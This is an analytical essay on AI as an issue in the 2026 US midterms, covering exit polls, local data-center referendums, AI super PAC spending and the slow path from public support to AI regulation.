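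Published figures also differ on how many voters think AI will mostly hurt society. CNN's early release had 57%, and a later report of NBC's poll had two-thirds. Early figures do change, because SSRS adjusts them to match the election results, as Edwards-Levy (2025) explains in *CNN exit polls find voters in key races dissatisfied with Trump*. But that adjustment can hardly explain a ten-point difference. Even if Democratic voters were 30 points more likely than Republican ones to expect harm, making the sample three points more Democratic would raise the total by only one point. Loose rounding or a different treatment of people who skipped the question is a more likely explanation. The AP's report after the election gives about six in ten, which lies between the two and is the safest figure to use. The identical 57% in Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) comes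 from October's ABC News poll of all adults, not from the exit poll.

Opposition to local data centers was more common than the belief that AI will mostly hurt society. In NBC's exit poll, 76% of voters opposed a data center in their community, and at least 16% of all voters must have done so without holding that belief. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that majorities opposed them in cities, suburbs and rural areas in the states it examined.

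### Forty-one local contests

Voters began deciding on data centers directly in spring 2026. In April, Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted about two to one to require public approval before the city offers tax incentives for projects worth more than $10 million. *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026) called the vote the first of its kind, though the measure does not ban data centers. The same month, voters in Festus, Missouri, removed every council member up for reelection after officials had backed a $6 billion data center (Clark, 2026, *Data Centers Are on the Ballot*). In June, more than 86% of voters in Monterey Park, California, supported a permanent citywide ban on data centers.

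The November contests fell into several kinds, which Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, sorts for the election reference site Ballotpedia. Voters approved 27 measures that limited data centers or expressed opposition to them:

- five full bans and 12 partial ones, which mostly target large facilities
- three six-month moratoriums, all in Maine
- two zoning measures, two requirements for voter approval and one demand for financial guarantees
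- two advisory questions in Illinois

Voters rejected 13 measures that favored data centers, including seven advisory questions, four proposals to rezone land in Wilmington, Ohio, and one to open more land to data centers in Boulder City, Nevada. The only one of the 41 results that favored the industry was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a review requirement for certain industrial developments, including data centers.

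Reporters have published at least six different totals, most of which fit together once one knows what each covers.

| Total | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | Byrne, 21 September | Measures in 2026 known by then, 34 of them due on 3 November |
| 44 | Redbud Consulting, in Common Dreams, before the vote | 3 November only |
| 41 | Bonatesta, 6 November | 3 November only |
| 47 | McCauley, 13 November | All measures decided in 2026, including six before 3 November |
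| 50 | Chen, from Ballotpedia's scorecard of 4 November | The 47, plus three due in December |
| 51 | McCauley's figures added together | The 47, plus four due in December |

The first total comes from Byrne (2026), *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*. In the following weeks, residents and councils added more measures, or Ballotpedia found more. The last of the December measures added to the list was a moratorium in Hollis, Maine, which McCauley (2026), *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, includes and Bonatesta does not. That measure accounts for the difference between 51 and the "at least 50" in Chen (2026), *Election results 2026*.

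Common Dreams' *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities* (2026) took the total of 44 from a different tracker. Most of the difference seems to come from Maine, where Common Dreams names eight towns with measures on the ballot and Bonatesta's categories include only four measures. Outside Maine, Common Dreams' total is 36 and Ballotpedia's is 37. Of Ballotpedia's 41 measures, 21 were in Ohio, seven in Illinois, four in Maine, three in Kansas and one in each of six other states.

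In 13 of the contests, voters limited data centers by voting no, so the common description of the result as 40 approved measures is wrong. No state banned data centers, although this is also a common claim. An article by survey researchers in The Conversation (2026) refers to "the outright ban on data center construction in Ohio", but the bans there covered individual towns and cities. The day after the election, the libertarian magazine Reason reported that the industry had won two contests, but the final count was one.

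The 40 wins are still remarkable, because support for a policy often shrinks between a poll and a referendum, as it did for gun background checks in Maine. Limits on data centers may have done better partly because they kept the town as it was. Doubtful voters often reject changes, which gave them a reason to vote for these limits but against a new gun rule. Residents also live with a data center's noise while sharing its gains with people outside the town.

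Money didn't help the industry much either. Voters in Oregon, Ohio, a city near Toledo, passed a restriction even though its opponents had raised $335,000, most of it from the developer Vantage Data Centers, and its supporters only $4,600, according to Clark. In Monterey Park, the developer had withdrawn in March and nobody campaigned formally against the ban, according to Governing, so the 86% vote for it is a weaker test of opinion than the Ohio result.

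However, these towns are not representative of the country. Residents put 31 of the 38 measures that Byrne counted in September on the ballot by collecting signatures, which they do where a project is near and neighbors are already angry. A town that welcomed its data center had no reason to hold a vote. The results show that organized local opposition usually wins, but national polls are better evidence of how widespread that opposition is.

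Voters from both parties took part. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told a Newsweek webinar that there was not much difference between Democrats and Republicans in the areas that passed restrictions. A Republican and a left-leaning independent founded Conserve Ohio, a committee that helped put bans on the ballot in ten towns.

The measures will also stop less construction than the headlines suggest. Many apply only above a threshold, typically 25 megawatts of electricity demand, or only for a limited time, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). State law often protects projects that already have permits. The limits may even raise the value of existing data centers by making new sites scarcer.

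### Did AI move votes to the Democrats?

Among voters who called AI crucial, 66% voted for Democrats for the House and 31% for Republicans, a lead of 35 points. These voters were 23% of the electorate, so they contributed about 8 points to the Democrats' national margin (23% of 35). This calculation does not show whether concern about AI changed how they voted.

An accounting contribution does not show what caused people's votes. About nine in ten voters called the cost of living a crucial or major issue, and about six in ten of those backed Democrats, according to the AP. If nearly all the rest backed Republicans, Democrats led by about 20 points among 90% of voters, which contributes 18 points to the national margin. Adding AI's 8 points would give 26, more than either party has won by in modern times. The sum is too high because most people who cared about AI also cared about prices, so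 the method counts them twice.

Measuring the effect of AI requires knowing how the 23% would have voted if AI had not been an issue. The table shows the effect under different assumptions. Each person who switches from one party to the other changes the margin by two votes.

| Assumption about the 23% if AI had not been an issue | Effect of AI on the national margin |
|---|---|
| All would have voted the same way | 0 points |
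| One in 20 of their Democratic voters would have voted Republican | 1.5 points |
| One in ten of their Democratic voters would have voted Republican | 3 points |
| They would have split evenly between the parties | 8 points |

The last assumption is very unlikely. In Pew's survey at the start of October, voters who called AI very important already favored Democrats by about 66% to 34%, not counting those without a major-party choice. The exit poll found almost exactly the same split, although Pew's group was about twice as large. Concern about AI had been growing among Democrats and shrinking among Republicans since 2023, so people who care about AI will lean Democratic even if the issue hasn't changed any votes.

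The article in The Conversation comes closest to testing whether opposition to data centers affects votes. Its survey of 1,000 adults in August 2026 found that 65% opposed data centers in their communities, including 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans. Opponents preferred the Democratic candidate for the House by 48% to 25%. Much of that gap reflects party affiliation rather than any effect of data centers on votes. If the sample was split evenly among Democrats, independents and Republicans, which would produce the 65% total, then 39% of the opponents were Democrats and 27% were Republicans.

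The authors tried to remove this effect by controlling for party, ideology and demographic characteristics, and opposition to data centers was still associated with an intention to vote Democratic. They conclude that the Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry "may have contributed" to their losses. The article gives no size for the association and does not list approval of Trump among the controls. Trump was the best-known champion of data centers, and before the election he told Americans that people who wanted to live in "squalor" should not have a data center. A Republican who had soured on Trump over prices or the war in Iran might have turned against both data centers and the party's candidates, which would produce the same association even if data centers had not affected the vote.

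Trump's unpopularity was large enough to explain the result without AI. In NBC's early figures, 38% of voters approved of him and 62% disapproved. If, for illustration, 85% of those who disapproved and 5% of those who approved voted for Democrats, Democrats would win about 55% of the vote. CBS News (2026) concluded from its exit poll that the election was "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump". Knox (2026) reported in *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* that voters preferred Democrats on almost every issue except immigration.

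The state legislative results also suggest a national wave. In the early counts in Bonatesta's report, Democrats gained a net 262 seats and increased their numbers in 33 states, while Republicans made no net gains in any chamber. A backlash against data centers would by itself have produced bigger gains near the projects and little change elsewhere. The local backlash may still have added to Democratic gains in particular states.

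Ohio's Senate races show how hard it is to separate the effect of data centers on votes from the effect of Trump's popularity. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, lost his seat there by nearly four points in 2024, when data centers were hardly an issue. In 2026 he promised in an advertisement to make data centers pay the full cost of their electricity, and he beat another Republican, Jon Husted. Nazzaro and Frazin report that the Republicans' Senate campaign committee had warned that data centers were an "anchor hanging around Husted's neck". But Trump carried Ohio by 11 points in 2024, and by 2026 he was hurting Republican candidates across the country. Data centers were one of several things that had changed between the two elections.

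In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott tried to avoid the backlash. He had called the state the future "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he said it would stop issuing new permits for data centers. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called this a pause "in name only" and won. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, thought Abbott would have done better if he had changed his position earlier and more strongly, but doubted that he would have won.

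Evidence from advertising weakens the Democrats' account. By election day, campaigns had spent about $173 million on ads about data centers, almost all of them negative, according to figures Clark cites from the tracking firm AdImpact. Before the vote, operatives from both parties told the New York Post that messages against data centers were performing poorly. Afterwards, an analyst compared advertising with results and found that Democrats who emphasized data centers in their ads tended to do worse than other Democrats, Reason reports.

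Christian Britschgi, who wrote the Reason article, still thought it had been "the data center election". His explanation is that Republicans had also turned against data centers, so Democrats had trouble standing out. Ohio fits this explanation, since Husted introduced a bill meant to protect households from the costs of large new electricity users, and Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican candidate for governor, opposed property tax breaks for the industry. Another explanation is that candidates advertise most in hard races. About $95 million of the $173 million went to Ohio, Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, all closely fought states, where winning margins are usually smaller than in safe seats whatever the advertisements are about. A fair comparison would measure each candidate against the normal vote in the district.

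People with a stake in the answer made most of the confident claims on either side. Lori Lodes, the president of Climate Power, told reporters that data centers "really defined affordability". Her group commissioned the Hart Research exit poll that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). That lead is much larger than the five points Democrats had on the economy in NBC's early figures, and it suggests that they had begun to own the issue, which neither party did in July. But voters who preferred the Democrats on data centers could still have chosen a candidate based on the price of gasoline. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress, a technology policy group, dismissed talk of an AI or data center election as "wish-casting".

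The most direct evidence against a large effect comes from Republican voters. CBS News reports that most self-identified Republicans opposed a new data center in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans. Even if Democrats won 55% of the national vote and all their voters opposed a local data center, more than a fifth of the electorate would have opposed one and voted for somebody else.

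AI probably added a point or less to the Democrats' national margin. Only 1% to 3% of voters chose it when they had to name one top issue, and a group that small, splitting 66 to 31 for Democrats, adds about a point at most. An effect of two or three points would require many voters to have switched parties over an issue they ranked below several others. That is possible, particularly if data centers made people angrier about prices, but no published survey shows it. Surveying the same people about AI and their vote in 2025 and again in November 2026 could test it.

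Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, called the result an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

### Electricity, water, jobs and extinction

Britschgi writes that voters' main concern about data centers is the price of electricity. That fits the 2025 elections and most of the advertising, but people gave more varied reasons in their own words. When the researchers in The Conversation asked respondents to explain their opposition, 28% mentioned environmental damage, such as the loss of water, 15% their quality of life, including noise, 13% distrust of AI and its makers, and 10% higher utility bills. Respondents may cite bills more often when a pollster lists them, as Politico's did. Environmental harm and cost also overlap, since a data center that drains the local reservoir can raise the water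 bill.

The ballot measures mostly concern the local effects of development. In Grove City, Ohio, voters must now approve any development that would use more than 50 acres of land, 20 megawatts of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day, according to Bonatesta. In Monterey Park, residents had complained of noise, air pollution and electricity rates. None of the approved measures that Bonatesta describes concerns what a company may do with the computers inside a data center. A factory or warehouse of the same size would have set off some of the same disputes.

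But people seem to object to data centers for reasons beyond their local effects. CBS News reported that voters who think AI does more harm than good opposed a local data center, while those who think it will help society were more open to one. In Cygnal's focus groups, people described "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether the facilities would increase surveillance. When moderators explained that data centers support GPS and Netflix, participants answered that those services were already working fine.

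Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, thought voters felt that the world was spinning faster and was "less and less in their control", rather than being angry about any one thing that AI was doing. Young union members in Michigan told him they feared for careers they had just begun. These are one strategist's impressions, but they help explain why a data center could attract so much anger. It is one of the few parts of the AI industry that people can see and vote against, whereas workers who expect to lose their jobs to software have no equivalent ballot measure.

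Voters who feared human extinction from AI also had little to vote on. The published exit poll questions do not separate catastrophic AI risk from everyday AI harms. In the survey reported in The Conversation, the nearest category is distrust of AI and the industry, at 13%. The respondent quoted wanted AI to be "proven safe" before companies deploy it on a massive scale. Some of that 13% may have had catastrophe in mind, but the same words could describe a fear of errors, fraud or lost privacy. About a third of Americans told pollsters in October that they saw a high risk of extinction from AI. That belief may have made some of them more willing to vote against a data center, though no survey has measured how many.

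Blocking a data center is also a poor way to reduce that risk. A company that loses a site in Ohio can look for one elsewhere, and the measures don't stop it from training the same models there. Clark warns against confusing local campaigns about physical infrastructure with the fight over how to govern AI.

A few candidates campaigned on AI itself. Manny Rutinel, who won a House seat in Colorado, made his work on state AI laws central to his campaign. Jon Ossoff, the Democratic senator from Georgia, went further and warned of human extinction from AI. He held a clear lead two weeks before the election, according to Political Wire, and electricity bills had helped to defeat two Republican commissioners in Georgia a year earlier. His campaign suggests that a senator in a competitive state could talk about extinction without obvious damage, but it can't show whether the warning won him any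 votes.

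## Campaign spending for and against AI regulation

Campaign spending is evidence of whether people with a lot at stake believed that AI could decide elections or frighten politicians, while exit polls measure whether AI mattered to voters. Super PACs are political committees that may spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Those focused on AI spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of the money went to primaries, and the two largest networks mostly avoided AI in their advertisements.

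### What donors pay for

A donor who wants to influence AI policy can try to change how people vote or how politicians behave. Advertisements meant to influence politicians need not mention AI. A legislator who sees a colleague lose after opposing an industry may decide to leave that industry alone, even if voters were thinking about other issues.

The cryptocurrency industry used the second method in 2024. Its super PAC, Fairshake, spent heavily against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio and claimed credit when he lost. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the model as raising a huge sum, punishing candidates who favor rules the industry opposes, and giving money to allies in both parties. The largest AI network copied this model and shares a strategist with Fairshake, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page of technology writer Molly White's spending tracker.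 The Brennan Center found that two of the network's main donors, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, had given $70 million to crypto super PACs in the previous election cycle.

White told NPR that electing one junior member of Congress would do little to shape AI law, so a major purpose of the spending was to send a message to other candidates (Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026)). On that view, money can influence candidates before anyone spends it, which gives a network a reason to announce large figures. Such figures need checking against federal filings.

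### The two networks and Guardrails Alliance

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that began in August 2025, favors light federal regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state AI laws. Its lead committee passes money to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave $25 million. The four supplied about 93% of the $80.8 million that the network's super PACs reported raising. The network had announced commitments of $140 million.

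Public First appeared a few months later to oppose it. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded the network, and it too has an arm for each party, Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values. It wants stricter rules and opposes blocking state laws unless adequate federal ones are in place. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, saying it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy (WYSU, 2026). By September the nonprofit had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

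Sledge reports that Anthropic prohibited the use of its gift for election work. The condition may matter less than it seems to, because paying for a nonprofit's other work frees other donors' money for campaigns. Anthropic's staff also gave directly, including $1 million from its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

Public First discloses less about its donors than its rival, Leading the Future. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticized this, and the criticism did not come from an opponent, since Transformer's publisher takes money from the Future of Life Institute. Public First Action does not have to name its donors, and it supplied about three-quarters of the money that Jobs and Democracy PAC had raised by the end of September and 94% of the money at Defending Our Values. Leading the Future names its large donors, but its nonprofit, Build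 American AI, does not have to. Leading the Future's affiliates have also been accused of hiding where their money goes. In a complaint to the Federal Election Commission, the Campaign Legal Center alleged that Think Big and American Mission had sent more than 90% of their spending to two Delaware corporations whose addresses are mail centers (Bloomberg Government, *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*, 2026).

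Critics say that Anthropic is paying for rules that would help its business. White told NPR that the fight mirrors the commercial rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. Both networks promote AI and get most of their money from the technology industry.

Democratic organizers founded Guardrails Alliance, a much smaller group, in June 2026 with money from tech workers. It campaigns for safety rules, workers' rights and less political influence for AI billionaires. It had nearly $400,000 in the bank at the end of that month, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

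### How much they spent

Published totals differ because they count different things. The higher totals come from the networks or from reporters. The lower totals come from trackers that read the filings and count only independent expenditures, which are payments for advertisements, mail and messages that support or oppose a named federal candidate.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
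| Total spending after the election, in NDTV Profit | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Independent expenditures in federal filings | $37.3 million | $26.4 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The figure for Public First's independent expenditures is the sum of the totals in Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* and *Defending Our Values PAC*, and is less than half of what the group says it spent. Some of the difference is money it passed on, such as $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 1047. Leading the Future's overall total may include spending on races outside Congress, since it spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida. According to the filings, Leading the Future spent more than Public First directly for and against congressional candidates,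 but Public First's network has the higher overall total.

These were large sums for a single issue but not for the election. Fairshake spent $166 million, and Elon Musk more than $445 million.

### The Bores primary

More than a third of the two networks' independent spending went to one race, the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district in Manhattan. One of the candidates, state assemblyman Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety of the most powerful AI models. Leading the Future made him its first target in November 2025 and began campaigning against him the next month.

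For months it was unclear whether the advertisements were working. When the two sides had spent $2.55 million, each gave Transformer a poll. Public First's poll had Bores in the lead and Leading the Future's did not (Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race*). Spending had reached $9.7 million by 4 June, according to Transformer's *NY House District 12 Primary*. By the vote on 23 June it was about $27 million, so most of the money arrived in under three weeks. Some of the late money came from four Anthropic employees, who gave about $2.1 million to Public First's lead committee between 8 and 11 June. On 12 June the committee sent $2 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which was supporting Bores.

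Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Other groups, including a super PAC funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, brought the total for Bores to $19 million, according to Fortune (2026). Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another Democrat, who won with 39% of the vote.

Leading the Future could claim to have beaten the author of a state AI law. But Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, and no AI company had spent heavily to elect him. On election night he told the two companies, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you". Both men favored regulation, so the result is poor evidence that voters rejected it. Nor does it support the idea that a strong regulatory record and $19 million are enough to win a primary. Bores blamed AI "oligarchs" for his defeat. The attacks may have lost him votes and the publicity may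 have won him some, but two polls paid for by the opposing sides are not enough to determine how many.

The race did more visible damage to the winning side's finances. OpenAI employees objected strongly to Brockman's part in it, and he backed out of a planned second gift of $25 million. OpenAI distanced itself from the network. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the network had named, said through a spokesman in October that he would not give again. That same month, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

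### Darline Graham's loss in South Carolina

Leading the Future's second-largest effort was for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, where Trump had won by 18 points. American Mission first spent about $374,000 on Lindsey Graham, then switched to Darline Graham and had spent another $1.2 million by July. In mid-October, Building the Future, a new committee linked to the network, started advertising for her. The committee exists to help candidates who favor data centers, and it spent $2.5 million, all of it on this race.

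Just after the vote, reporters estimated that the network had spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million supporting Graham, and later filings raised the total to $5.2 million. Her opponent, the Democrat Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and ran on protecting children online and keeping phones out of schools. Graham lost with 46.5% of the vote, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

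Carson concluded that "being pro-data center can't help you". The race supports that modest claim better than the idea that data centers defeated her. Democrats won in many places where they usually lose, and Building the Future entered the race only as her seat began to look unsafe, so the extra money was partly a response to her weakness. But Andrews's nickname for her shows that a Democratic campaign thought the link was worth attacking. The network's early money is better explained as support for a favorite, like most of its spending.

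### Why the win rates mislead

Of the 48 candidates Leading the Future supported, 41 had won (85%), compared with 10 of Public First's 17 (59%). Each network had seven candidates who had not won, though two of Leading the Future's were in races still uncalled. The rates differ because Leading the Future supported more winners, and a network can raise its rate by giving to candidates who are certain to win.

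Fairshake claimed to have backed winners in 86 of 93 races, about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of Fairshake's money went to losing candidates.

Leading the Future did the same in its primaries. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reports that in the spring the group promised $1.5 million to three Republicans in reliably Republican districts, two of whom already had Trump's endorsement. In the general election the networks mostly avoided competitive races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to such races.

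Comparing only contested seats is fairer, so the table covers the competitive races in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), two later results from Montana and California, and Florida's 25th District, which Miller and colleagues call hotly contested.

| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Guardrails Alliance | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | For Graham (R), $5.2 million | | | Andrews (D) |
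| North Carolina 1st | For Buckhout (R), $509,000 | | Against Buckhout, $612,000 | Davis (D) |
| Montana 1st | For Flint (R), $590,000 | | Against Flint, over $1 million | Flint's Democratic opponent |
| Florida 25th | For Moskowitz (D), over $300,000 | For Singer (R), $857,000 | | Moskowitz (D) |
| Colorado 8th | | Against Evans (R), $599,000 | | Rutinel (D) |
| Alabama 2nd | | For Marques (R), $960,000 | | Figures (D) |
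| Nebraska Senate | | For Ricketts (R), $263,000 | | Ricketts (R) |
| California 34th | | | Against Gomez (D), over $1 million | Gonzalez-Torres |

Leading the Future was on the winning side in one of its four races, which received about 5% of its spending on the four. Public First was on the winning side in two of four, which received about a third of its spending, and Guardrails Alliance in all three of its races. This count slightly understates the success of the two big networks, because they spent some of this money in primaries, where Buckhout and Marques won before losing in November. It may also overstate Public First's success. Bores was only one of its seven losing candidates, so it must have lost some races that are not in the table.

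Party affiliation explains these results much better than AI does. The Republican lost all six races between a Republican and a Democrat. Leading the Future had supported three of those Republicans, and Public First had supported two and opposed the sixth. The Republicans backed by the pro-regulation side did no better than those backed by the industry's side. The national swing cannot explain Gomez's loss to his challenger, Angela Gonzalez-Torres, because both are Democrats. Guardrails Alliance also spent $300,000 supporting her, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. But this is only one race, and challengers from the left have beaten Democratic incumbents without help from AI groups.

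### What the advertisements talked about

Leading the Future's first advertisement in Texas supported Chris Gober, a lawyer who had worked for Musk. It called him a "Trump conservative" and praised American technology investment and the race against China, but did not mention AI directly (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). In the Illinois Democratic primaries three months later, the AI and crypto super PACs promised to fight Trump's administration and support liberal policies, and only occasionally alluded to their industries (Fortune, 2026). Each message suited the voters of that primary. The early attack on Bores was an exception because it addressed AI directly, criticizing a patchwork of state AI rules.

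Curi (2026), in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, found that Public First's television and digital advertisements, like its rival's, largely avoided AI. This is more revealing in Public First's case. Most voters want stricter rules, so an industry group has an obvious reason not to mention that it wants lighter ones. Public First had a popular position to advertise, and its strategists still preferred other subjects. They seem to have believed, as the issue rankings suggested, that voters agreed with them about AI but would choose a candidate for other reasons. In some primaries, AI also did not help voters tell the candidates apart, as with Bores and Lasher.

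By October other groups judged the issue differently. Guardrails Alliance ran advertisements about AI against politicians of both parties in Arizona, Montana, North Carolina and California, and the Democratic group Tomorrow Together attacked Republicans' record on AI in four states. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, promoted AI in Kansas and warned that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would regulate it for their own benefit. The Republican it supported lost. The change between the spring primaries and October is some of the better evidence that AI's salience rose during the year, because the groups that acted on it spent money to do so.

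None of the advertisements these reports describe was about human extinction or losing control of AI, although many of Public First's donors had entered the field because they feared those outcomes. The candidates who raised catastrophic risk did so in their own campaigns. Abdul El-Sayed, who won Michigan's Senate seat with the support of Guardrails Alliance, wanted to ban superintelligence and called AI the most important issue of the election, but he tied the issue to jobs and the cost of living. Jon Ossoff of Georgia used his victory speech to mock tech leaders who build bunkers while warning of extinction.

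### What each side says the results prove

Carson called the November election "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts" and predicted that AI safety would be a litmus test for candidates in 2028. His description of the election omits the pro-regulation Republicans who lost alongside industry-backed ones. He had earlier called the Bores primary, his most expensive defeat, a "tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", since it showed that the safety movement could raise money and, he claimed, pushed OpenAI away from Leading the Future (Encode AI). Brockman's retreat gives some support to the claim about OpenAI.

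Shaunna Thomas, who founded Guardrails Alliance, credited the revolt against data centers and said that siding with the tech industry had been a catastrophe for Republicans. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective, a former adviser to President Biden, argued more narrowly that members of Congress will now fear voters on this issue more than they fear pro-AI money. Early signs support his argument. After Leading the Future had spent over $2 million on him, Donalds came out for state AI rules that the network's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who received $1.1 million in support from the network, called for federal guardrails.

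Leading the Future says it will spend again in 2028. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, gave the least triumphant and perhaps most realistic reading when he said that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". A determined minority can therefore block a federal law without winning any contested seats. The same rule is an obstacle to the national law that Leading the Future wants, which would override state laws.

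## Whether public support became law

From 2023 to 2026, most Americans told pollsters that they wanted the government to control AI. States passed well over a hundred AI laws in 2025 alone, but few addressed the dangers that had worried the strategists. California and New York adopted binding safety rules for the most powerful models, in forms that leading AI companies could accept. Congress adopted no such rules. A month after the 2026 midterms, President Trump signed the federal law that politicians had tied most openly to voters. It speeds up energy permits and makes new data centers pay for their power.

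### Why business wins on quiet issues

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, the political scientist Pepper Culpepper (2011) studied the rules on corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan. Few voters follow takeover law, and Culpepper found that company managers usually got the rules they wanted. He argues that their influence came from lobbying better than anyone else and from legislators' deference to their expertise, rather than from campaign donations. He concludes in the last chapter that "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

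Politicians have a reason to overrule business only when they think voters are watching. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, adds that voters have limited attention, so they can discipline politicians on only a few issues at a time. News coverage largely determines which ones. Business also loses influence when companies disagree with one another.

Business can win even when the public is paying attention. In two Swiss referendums that Culpepper compares, united business groups lost on executive pay but won on an inheritance tax by persuading voters that the tax would kill small and medium-sized firms. Opponents of California's SB 1047 made a similar argument about startups.

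AI had low salience until 2026, so on Culpepper's account AI companies should have won most early disputes, whatever the polls showed. They should have started losing when the public began to pay attention or when the companies disagreed among themselves. Britain fits the first prediction, since its Labour government promised a law on powerful models and never introduced a bill.

### The wave of 2023

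Congress took up AI quickly after ChatGPT's release. Sam Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 and suggested that the government license the most powerful models. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine "AI Insight Forums", closed to the press and public, where senators heard from technology executives and other guests. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, argue that this secrecy helped kill the legislation because the public never learned what the bills would do or why they mattered. They are not neutral, since they had asked Schumer for open hearings at the time, but the forums clearly fit Culpepper's account of quiet politics.

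In a 2024 report, Schumer's working group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Bills on deceptive AI in elections, political advertising, high-risk systems and personal data all failed. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations, which may be as good an explanation as secrecy.

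President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, which did not need approval from Congress, required companies training models above a certain size to report their safety tests to the government. Two days later, Britain opened its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a non-binding declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Public concern about AI had risen sharply that year, but researchers and laboratory heads had been warning governments directly, and many of them attended the summit. Their access to officials explains the timing at least as well as pressure from voters does.

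The repeal of Biden's executive order on AI is a better test of what voters demanded. Few voters had heard of the order when Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and he suffered no visible political damage.

Congress did act on one everyday AI harm. In spring 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-made ones, without their consent. The House vote was 409 to 2. Large technology companies supported the bill, so legislators did not have to choose between business and the public.

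### Newsom's veto and what he signed a year later

SB 1047 had more support from voters than from the people who had Governor Gavin Newsom's ear, though the wide swings between the rival polls suggest that most Californians knew little about it. In his veto message of 29 September 2024, Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, did not mention public opinion. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he made three objections to the bill:

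- It covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. This could give the public "a false sense of security".
- It ignored whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and applied strict standards even to basic functions.
- It did not rest on an empirical analysis of how AI systems were developing.

Newsom also wrote that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Earlier that month, he had said less formally that the decision on such a bill "depends on who the last person on the call was", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

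KQED reported that industry insiders lobbied the governor's office heavily during the month he had to decide on the bill. OpenAI had hired its first lobbyist in Sacramento that spring, and technology companies had spent the year lobbying alongside the California Chamber of Commerce. According to Transformer's opinion piece *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had hired a confidant of Newsom's. The piece attributes the veto to his presidential ambitions, which is speculation. Newsom also heard from prominent supporters of the bill, including Elon Musk and more than 125 people from the entertainment industry.

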